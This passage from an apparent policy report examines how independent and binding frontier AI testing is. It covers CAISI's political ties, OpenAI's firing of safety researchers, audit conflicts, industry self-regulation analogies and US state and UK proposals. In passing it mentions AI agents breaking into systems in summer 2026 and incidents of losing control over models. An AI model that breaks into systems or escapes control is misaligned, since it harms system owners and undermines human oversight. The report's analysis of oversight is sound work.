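Notified bodies have missed serious problems before. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification firm, approved the quality management system of PIP, a French breast implant maker. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors for years, until a French government inspection exposed the fraud in 2010. The case shows that an auditor who relies on a company's records can miss deliberate deception, though it doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland went easy on a paying client. An AI provider could similarly deceive an auditor by keeping unfavourable test results out of its technical documentation.

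The shortage of notified bodies may temporarily weaken their incentive to please clients, because a firm with a long waiting list can replace a client it loses. But the waiting list also gives the firm a reason to work quickly, which could make its assessments less thorough.

The same conflict arises outside the Act's high-risk rules. Under the Code of Practice, the provider picks the independent evaluators who test its model, and companies that signed the White House Accord hire their own external auditors.

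### CAISI and the White House

A public institute is financially independent of the developer but still depends on politicians. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, but the Associated Press reported for ABC News in November 2026 that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

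The centre also lost two directors in 2026. The government hired one in April and dismissed them within days, and the next resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director. Even without political interference, this turnover would make it harder for a small team to plan research and keep specialists.

Critics of the reporting arrangement fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the public needs nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy on such powerful technology. Others argue that working closely with the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

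Both views are plausible. An institute that warns of a dangerous model achieves little if no senior official listens, and CAISI could use a larger budget. But an institute close to senior officials can give useful private advice while its public reports become less believable. If CAISI announced that a model was safe, outsiders would have to ask whether its staff had reached that conclusion themselves. Publishing the tests would help answer that question. The US road safety agency, for example, publishes its crash test results.

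In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. The pause apparently began before the new reporting arrangement, so the arrangement probably didn't cause it. But each makes the other more worrying, because the public now has less evidence for detecting political influence just as the risk of it has grown.

OpenAI had by then also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer may sincerely want CAISI to have skilled staff, because that makes its findings worth more to the developer. Still, it is somewhat awkward for a testing body when one of its main advocates is a company it tests.

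The AI Office is also subject to political pressure, because it is part of the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to step up regulation, partly because they feared economic and geopolitical costs. The officials who review a Model Report from an American company therefore answer to politicians who must also consider relations with Washington. A company can challenge a fine in court, but if the Commission decides not to investigate, the people affected by the model have fewer options.

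### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on a company's employees, who know which tests went badly and which questions to ask. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

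OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a joint letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

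Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive material, including the details of unreleased models and security weaknesses. An employee who ignored those controls could do real damage, even with good intentions.

However, the effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. An OpenAI employee who is unsure whether an answer to METR is allowed now has a strong reason to say less, and METR may never learn what it missed. Written rules on which staff may talk to evaluators, and about what, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who answer questions honestly. An evaluator could ask for such rules as a condition of its work, but under a voluntary arrangement the company can refuse.

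The AI Office has a separate channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, according to Politis. They can use it to reach a public authority that can then demand documents. The channel is designed for reporting problems, though, and can't replace the routine conversations through which an outside evaluator learns how a company works.

### One agency sets and applies the threshold

Executive Order 14409 creates a different kind of conflict, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, both helps set the standard for dangerous hacking abilities and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this makes the procedure less credible because nobody outside is assigned to catch errors.

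The NSA has unusual expertise in hacking, so it is a sensible choice to help design the benchmark. But if the benchmark understates the abilities of models that work slowly and patiently, the NSA might never discover the mistake, because it would apply the same faulty test to each new model. A separate assessor could notice that a model had failed the benchmark yet broken into a realistic network in another test.

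The NSA may also have its own interests. It gathers foreign intelligence partly by exploiting weaknesses in software, so a model that finds them could be useful to it. The NSA wouldn't necessarily misclassify a model, but with a secret benchmark the public couldn't tell if it did.

### Proposals for more independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new US body to oversee private AI auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies do choose most of their private evaluators, but CAISI and AISI also test models, so the proposal overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies and vendors they select.

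Accreditation would address incompetence by having the clearinghouse set minimum standards, so a firm with no experience of testing AI agents couldn't sell a superficial audit. But experts still disagree about how to evaluate frontier models. An accrediting body could check an auditor's staff, security and procedures fairly easily, but it would have trouble judging whether the tests themselves were good. Demanding requirements could also exclude small groups with unusual skills from a field that already has too few qualified evaluators. Accreditation alone also wouldn't remove the conflict of interest over payment, as the EU's system of notified bodies shows.

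Pooled funding would deal with that conflict more directly. If companies pay the clearinghouse and it pays the auditors, an auditor doesn't lose its fee by reporting problems. But the fees would be optional, so a company that disliked its audits could leave and stop paying. Losing one or two of the largest developers could badly damage the fund. A compulsory fee would avoid this, but Congress would have to impose it.

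If a neutral body assigned auditors, companies could not pick a lenient one. The proposal goes further here than American financial auditing, which is one of its models. In that system, a board under government oversight inspects the auditors of public companies, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

Assigning auditors could, however, reduce their access. Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" after the two had worked together for some time. It might have shown much less to a firm it hadn't chosen, especially if that firm also worked for a competitor. The clearinghouse could let companies object to an auditor on specific grounds, such as poor security, though a company could abuse this right to reject strict auditors. Without a legal right of access, an assigned auditor would still depend on the developer's cooperation.

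The clearinghouse might also face political pressure. Its proponents argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so they want private firms to do the audits under government supervision. But the federal government would create the clearinghouse, and an administration that could replace its leaders might influence which auditors it accredits or assigns. Spreading the work among several firms would still help, because it is harder to quietly pressure them all than to pressure one small institute.

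The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more modest change to address the NSA's dual role. Federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the national security centre that MITRE runs, would assess the models, and government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres do technical work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside business, so they don't rely on money from AI developers and have no financial stake in whether a model crosses the threshold. Several already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity.

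The extra assessment would take time and money, though less than building a new organisation. This is probably the easiest proposal to carry out, because the centres exist and already have government contracts. But the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors. The centres could catch a technical error by the NSA and would have no reason to favour a developer, but they would be less able to resist if the department wanted a particular answer.

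## The trade-off between flexibility and stringency

Even an independent, well-funded assessor can check only what the regime covers. A voluntary partnership can replace its tests quickly but needs the developer's consent. Binding regulation can require more than a voluntary partnership, but it is harder to correct.

Voluntary partnerships gain flexibility at the expense of stringency. Because they rely on consent, a test is easy to replace, but developers can also easily refuse the new one. This trade-off doesn't always hold, since some regimes in other industries have been both flexible and demanding, and some have been neither.

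### Rules set in advance and standards applied afterwards

The law professor Louis Kaplow analysed a closely related choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, in his sense, settles what the law requires before anyone acts, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, lets a court or regulator decide afterwards. Despite their name, the EU's harmonised standards work more like Kaplow's rules, because they give companies detail in advance.

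Kaplow compares the effort that rules and standards require. With a rule, the lawmaker works out the right speed for a stretch of road once, and drivers only have to read the sign. With a standard, each driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable, and the court has to work it out again in every dispute. A rule therefore takes less effort overall when the same situation comes up often. A standard takes less when situations are rare or very different from each other, because most of the work behind a detailed rule would go into cases that never arise.

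The AI Act contains both rules and standards in Kaplow's sense. The presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk is a rule. Article 15's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy and Article 55's requirement that providers evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods are standards. As evaluation methods improve, Article 55 requires providers to use the better ones, without an amendment.

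Binding law can therefore be flexible, but providers can dispute what vague duties require. A provider usually knows more than the regulator about what a stricter test would cost, and it can exaggerate that cost to defend a cheaper test as appropriate. So a modest but precise rule may require more in practice than an ambitious but vague one.

By Kaplow's reasoning, detailed rules suit hiring software better than frontier models, because many employers use similar tools, whereas few companies release frontier models and each model differs from the last. The delay in the EU's harmonised standards matters most for high-risk systems, where a shared rule would prevent the most duplicated work.

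American radiation protection combines a rule, which caps a worker's dose at five rem a year (a rem is a unit of radiation dose), with a standard, which requires operators to keep doses as low as they reasonably can. *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a white paper by Stoneturn Consultants for a US government commission, reports that the average dose among exposed workers at nuclear power plants had fallen by over 90% since 1979. In 2008, only five workers at these plants received more than two rem. The fixed cap had fallen behind both industry practice and scientific opinion, so a plant that merely obeyed it could have exposed its workers to far more radiation than its competitors did.

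### An illustrative model of participation

A simple model shows why needing developers' consent limits how demanding a voluntary scheme can be. The numbers are invented, and the developer in the model cares only about money.

In a voluntary scheme, a developer accepts a demand if the cost of meeting it, *c*, is at most the benefit of taking part, *b*. The cost includes staff time and delay, and the benefit can include useful findings, a better reputation and easier access to government contracts. Under a law, refusing also carries a chance *p* of a fine *F*, so the developer accepts if *c* is at most *b* + *pF*.

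Suppose a thorough set of tests costs a developer €10 million and its benefit to the developer, *b*, is €4 million. The developer won't run the tests voluntarily, because it would lose €6 million. Suppose a law then sets a fine of €300 million for skipping them, which is 3% of a turnover of €10 billion. The expected fine is at least €6 million only if *p*, the probability of being fined, is at least 6/300, or 2%.

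| Chance of a fine for refusing | Most expensive demand the developer accepts |
|---|---|
| None (voluntary scheme) | €4 million |
| 1% | €7 million |
| 2% | €10 million |
| 5% | €19 million |
| 10% | €34 million |

With a 1% chance of a fine, the law leads to more testing than the voluntary scheme, but still not to the thorough tests. Smaller companies are harder to deter. Under Article 101, the largest possible fine for a provider with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million, so the chance of paying it has to reach 40% to make up the same €6 million.

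The model also shows a conflict between stringency and reach. If three developers value taking part at €2 million, €4 million and €12 million, tests that cost each developer €10 million will attract only the third. An institute that wants all three to take the same tests must keep the cost to each developer at or below €2 million. It could negotiate different tests with each developer, but the results would be harder to compare.

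An institute can make its tests more demanding without coercion by raising *b* or lowering *c*. It can raise *b* by producing more useful findings and lower *c* by testing faster. Speed may matter more than what the testers charge. If a new model would bring in €60 million a month, a two-week delay costs about €30 million.

The model assumes that every demand is worth meeting. If the €10 million pays for an outdated test that every new AI model passes, full compliance with the law adds no safety. A mistaken requirement can also do harm. A test that rewarded an AI model for refusing every chemistry question would make it useless to chemists, and determined attackers might still jailbreak it. An institute can drop such a test as soon as a developer points out the problem, but under a strongly enforced law, every provider would have to keep passing it until the law was changed.

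The model also omits developers who leave the market. Suppose a small foreign company expects to earn €5 million from its AI model in Europe. With the same €4 million benefit and €10 million cost, it would be €1 million worse off complying than leaving, so it would leave even if a fine for refusing to comply were certain. The largest developers earn too much in Europe for a cost of this size to drive them out.

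Finally, a company may only appear to comply. If €2 million buys documents that look like the result of a €10 million assessment, *p* is then the chance that an official notices the difference, which is probably much lower than the chance of noticing an outright refusal.

### Cooperation with sanctions behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators don't have to choose between persuading companies and punishing them. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Most enforcement happens at the base, where the regulator advises and persuades. A company that doesn't respond gets a warning, then a civil penalty, then perhaps a criminal one. At the top, the regulator suspends or revokes its licence. When the company starts to cooperate again, the regulator does too.

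On this theory, companies cooperate with a regulator's mildest measures because they know it can impose harsher ones. The regulator seldom needs its harshest sanctions, which saves money and avoids turning well-meaning companies into opponents who hide information. In the model, the threat adds *pF* to the developer's calculation even if the authority never collects a fine.

The same can happen in a scheme that is voluntary on paper. If a developer thinks there is a 3% chance that refusing CAISI will lead to government action costing it €200 million, refusing has an expected cost of €6 million, which is enough to make it accept the thorough tests. The US directive that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 may have had this effect on other developers, though nobody has measured it.

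The AI Office's procedure looks much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with dialogues at the base, formal requests above them, and fines and withdrawals at the top. The United States lacks most of the middle levels. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator with only one drastic sanction was weak, because companies know it can rarely justify using that sanction. A developer that gave CAISI two days for testing instead of two weeks could reasonably expect that nobody would shut down its model for that.

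Responsive regulation works only if the regulator notices when a company stops cooperating and is willing to act. For at least a few years, outsiders cannot distinguish a regulator that is unwilling to go beyond persuasion from one whose threats work perfectly. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators would grow too close to companies, and wanted public interest groups to have access to the same information and take part in the negotiations. These groups cannot do so under the American testing framework because it is unpublished.

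### A chemical industry code without sanctions

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can happen when the upper part of the pyramid is missing. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable view of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's trade association started Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

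The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but none specified how much a company had to cut its pollution. Each company assessed itself every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but after a decade it had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

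The companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. A method that controls for lasting differences between companies found no significant effect in either direction, so the evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Total toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress that had nothing to do with its membership. Supporters of voluntary AI testing face the same difficulty when they point to better safeguards, which may have improved for reasons other than the testing.

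*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection and moral hazard among the problems of such programmes. Adverse selection means that poor performers join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard means that members stop trying once they have joined because nobody checks. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, also found that Responsible Care suffered from collective action problems, in which each company gains by leaving the effort to others.

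A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a worse result. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants, while pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year. The study used statistical methods designed to account for companies choosing whether to join.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents, preventing an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants each year, depending on the estimation method. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. In the model's terms, *b* is larger for preventing accidents. Similarly, AI developers may accept demanding tests for dangers that also threaten them, but resist tests for harms that fall mainly on others.

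King has since written in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and discipline members with the threat of regulation or pressure from outside groups. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khaneha, 2019), a study of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

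This may be because certifiers checked a company's management practices, which it could improve without cutting its pollution much. The White House Accord could run into the same problem. Its external auditors will assess internal controls that each company largely designs for itself, so a company could pass an audit by meeting weak requirements.

### Peer review in the nuclear industry

American nuclear power companies regulated themselves more successfully. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry.

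INPO sent about 20 inspectors to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Many of them worked for other power companies, so they knew what to look for. An inspection took five to six weeks, including preparation and writing. INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting.

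The industry's insurer also charged higher premiums to plants with poor grades. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. INPO could afford to pay its staff industry salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, almost ten times CAISI's current budget.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about serious safety problems, including employees who slept on the job. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox suggest that INPO may have succeeded because of the NRC, which they describe, in a borrowed phrase, as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

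Nuclear safety improved considerably in the following decades, but both INPO and the NRC oversaw every American plant. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much each contributed.

The comparison between nuclear power and AI is also imperfect. Both industries have few leading companies, and an accident at one company could damage the others in its industry. But nuclear operators competed little with each other and used a few known designs. AI developers compete fiercely over a technology that changes every few months, so they have more to lose by delaying a release or showing their work to a rival's engineers.

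INPO's secrecy also limited its influence. It told the executives everything, and it met the NRC regularly and told it about serious problems at specific plants, but the public saw almost nothing. INPO fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep its assessments private, and won in 1993. Stoneturn Consultants argued that INPO would never reach its full power unless it published its conclusions.

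The regulator could also be weak. In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they prepared an emergency order to shut it down. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that senior officials held off, partly to spare the plant's finances. When workers inspected the reactor in February 2002, they found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel vessel. The NRC had the legal power to shut the plant, but *p* was close to zero during those months.

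Voluntary schemes without a regulator ready to step in have failed in other industries. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices. The oil spill commission also describes how American power companies adopted a voluntary plan for storing coal ash while the government held back from regulating it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

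### Faster approval of medical devices

In the 2000s, the EU and the US both had binding rules for medical devices, but EU approval was quicker and less demanding. A notified body could approve a high-risk device in the EU if the manufacturer showed that it was safe and performed as intended. The US Food and Drug Administration usually also wanted clinical evidence that the device was effective for patients.

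In a 2016 study in the medical journal *BMJ*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 27% of the devices approved first in the EU and 14% of those approved first in the United States. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the devices, the rate was 2.9 times as high for those approved first in the EU (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

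Companies' choices may explain some of this gap. A company with a riskier or more unusual device had good reason to start in Europe, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure. The result supports a link between easier approval and later problems, but the true effect could be much smaller than 2.9.

Europe also authorised some devices sooner than the United States. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found a gap of three to seven years for the heart devices they examined. Earlier authorisation could save lives if a device works and the patient has no good alternative. However, one of the *BMJ* researchers said in TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* that European doctors seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending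 a device. If so, many patients benefited less from early authorisation than the gap suggests.

Binding regulation didn't give outsiders much information either. Wild and colleagues could not get the clinical data that notified bodies had used, so they relied on assessments by Austrian health authorities. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a 2012 review, describes researchers who asked the manufacturers of 192 devices with safety problems for details such as which body had approved each device. Only four manufacturers provided the information.

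The breast implant maker PIP committed its fraud under the same European system. TÜV Rheinland's auditors announced their visits, which gave the company time to hide the industrial silicone it was using. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law had not required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine a manufacturer's business records unless there were signs of a problem.

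The EU's response shows how slowly binding law can correct a mistake. The Commission recommended surprise audits in 2013, three years after the fraud came to light, but the EU did not adopt a regulation making them compulsory until 2017, and that regulation applied only from May 2021. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires periodic audits under Annex VII but doesn't mention surprise ones.

### Delegated checks at Boeing

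An American manufacturer can't sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The FAA lets engineers employed by the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf, because it can't hire enough experts. In January 2011, the oil spill commission praised this as a good example of industry and government "sharing" experts. Between the 1950s and 1991, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold.

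Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. By the time the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing was choosing and managing the employees who acted for the agency.

In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator, and that Boeing had recognised that such a delay could be catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but didn't tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

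Aviation became much safer during decades of delegation, so the practice is not dangerous in itself. The MAX investigation suggests the problem was that the engineers who were supposed to represent the regulator depended on Boeing's managers. A binding regime can lose much of its stringency in this way while the law looks as strict as before. Internal control under the AI Act delegates more than the FAA did, since none of the provider's employees has to represent the authority.

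After the crashes, the FAA still had the legal power to ground the MAX. It did so for 20 months, and Boeing had to change the software before the aircraft could carry passengers again. With only a testing agreement, the FAA could only have asked Boeing to stop.

### The case against early rules for AI

The best argument for keeping AI tests voluntary is that nobody yet knows which tests predict serious harm. If a 2023 law had required frontier models to score below human experts on written biology questions, models would have started exceeding that limit the following year. Officials would then have had to ban useful models or ignore the law. The few people who can evaluate frontier models would have been busy running the required test, and firms that sold it would have lobbied to keep it.

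Voluntary schemes also let companies and governments try an approach before they agree on the details. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the White House Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions open.

Strong evidence, including METR's experience with Mythos 5, supports the worry about outdated tests. Testers also make mistakes and need to correct them quickly. AISI could tighten its rules on internet access after the July incident without waiting for new legislation, whereas Europe took 11 years after the PIP fraud to make surprise audits compulsory.

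But this is mainly an argument against writing particular tests into law. It is much weaker against duties to give evaluators access, keep records or report serious incidents, which stay useful when the tests change. Article 55 of the AI Act mostly avoids this problem because it names no test. Raposo's complaint that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems is harder to judge before those requirements apply.

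### The case against relying on consent

A voluntary test may be only as demanding as companies will accept. Companies have the strongest reasons to refuse a test when it could delay a profitable release, and competition makes any delay more expensive. An institute that knows this may never propose its most demanding tests, so the public record would show no refusals and a high rate of cooperation.

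Responsible Care is the best evidence for this argument, at least where better behaviour mostly benefits outsiders. The AI companies' patchy record of showing that they kept their 2023 commitments also supports it, though that record measures what the companies disclosed more than what they did.

The claim is too strong for dangers that companies also want to avoid. Developers let AISI search their models for jailbreaks, which resembles the chemical companies' better record on accidents. But this access doesn't show that developers would be equally open to tests for, say, whether a chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it.

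Binding regulation is not always enough either. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant, PIP breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX were all subject to it, and in each case the checks failed even though a public authority could have stopped the company. For the AI Act, the chance that someone notices a violation and acts on it will probably matter more than the size of the maximum fine.

Nobody could currently repeat the Responsible Care study for AI. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because American law made both report their emissions in the same way, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers publish results from different tests, run under different conditions, and AISI and CAISI keep many of their results private. Even people who prefer voluntary testing might therefore want a law that makes developers report comparable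 results, because they can't otherwise show that voluntary testing works.

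## Arrangements that combine the two

A law can require developers to disclose their tests, or to give outside testers access, without specifying which tests they run. The EU's Code of Practice works partly this way, since companies choose their own methods but must meet the legal duties behind it. Three American states have passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure. Politicians and researchers in Washington and London have proposed stronger powers.

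### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Extra duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have revenues above $500 million a year (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

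A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model and protects the model's weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish a report on its risk assessments, including their results and the involvement of any outside evaluators, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

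SB 53 turns the promises in a company's own framework into legal duties. It sets no test or passing score, and it doesn't require outside testing. The consequences of a bad result depend on the framework. If a company promised not to release models above a certain level of risk and releases one anyway, the state's attorney general can sue, but a company that promised only to "consider" the result faces much less legal risk. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

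This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, discusses how detailed the frameworks should be, among other choices. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own precautions, letting public bodies verify their claims, and using the evidence to write better laws later.

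California also has to decide which companies the law should cover. The revenue threshold exempts small firms from most duties, but it also exempts developers that have raised billions from investors and sell very little. The state's technology department recommends changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

California also has yet to settle how to sort the incident reports that developers send to its Office of Emergency Services. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Many of the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 might therefore not have qualified, although they revealed a lot about how the models behave. A lower threshold would produce more warnings, but officials would have to pick out the few serious ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues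 want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The penalties are modest. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation while the bill was in the legislature. A developer that cared only about money would spend at most $1 million to avoid a fine for one violation, even if it was certain to be caught. Several violations could cost more, and a public lawsuit might do more damage than the fine.

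### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

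New York differs from California mainly in having a new office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can make rules. If frameworks are too vague, the office may be able to demand more detail without new legislation. New York could therefore correct its system faster, though much depends on whether the office can hire people who understand frontier models.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring outside audits. Its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year begin only in 2028. The fines match New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

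The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an intermediate version of the bill, gives a developer's auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, though the developer can insist on review at its own offices and forbid note-taking. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

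The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements for frameworks, not whether its models are safe, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. But the audit could catch failures that model testing misses, such as Anthropic's missing classifiers, if the framework had promised those classifiers.

### British plans for a regulator

None of the state laws gives a public institute the right to test a model. On 13 July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, called for a UK regulator with that right. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which the regulator could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when someone identifies harms. The institute praised AISI's technical capacity but said that it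 was disconnected from regulatory action, so nobody had to act on the risks it found.

Under this proposal, access would be compulsory, but the tests and release conditions could vary by model. AISI would be the obvious body to run the tests. After a bad result, the regulator could make the developer add safeguards before a public launch, whereas the EU's AI Office may see the full report only after the launch.

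The UK government has promised something similar since 2024. Labour's election manifesto that year proposed binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the voluntary testing agreements were working but that a bill would make them legally binding and give AISI more independence from the government. The bill was repeatedly delayed. MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that a draft could appear in April or May 2026 if a consultation began in October 2025. AISI was still relying on voluntary agreements in autumn 2025.

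Ministers have defended this system by arguing that existing regulators, such as those for medicine and finance, can deal with most AI where people use it. They can also point to AISI's record of testing more than 30 systems without legal powers. Ritchie replies in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI has no power to respond to a serious risk itself or to compel a developer to cooperate.

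The ministers' argument is reasonable while developers cooperate, but it looked much weaker when AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. A British regulator might not have got access either, because the power to set conditions for release gives it little influence over a model that isn't offered in Britain.

The EU has the reverse problem, because the AI Office has legal powers but does little testing of its own. In July 2026, the Commission announced plans for a dedicated capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity risks, according to Simmons & Simmons. It should start work in 2027 and assess models before or as they reach the EU market. If it gets enough skilled staff, the EU will have something close to AISI's testing, backed by the AI Act's legal powers.

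### Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is a House bill introduced on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) largely repeats the state laws' duties on frameworks, annual audits and incident reports. It also covers loss of control over a model even when nobody is injured, so more incidents like those of the summer would have to be reported within 72 hours.

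The strictest duties apply to companies that have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each must hire an "independent verification organisation", a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The procedure is as follows:

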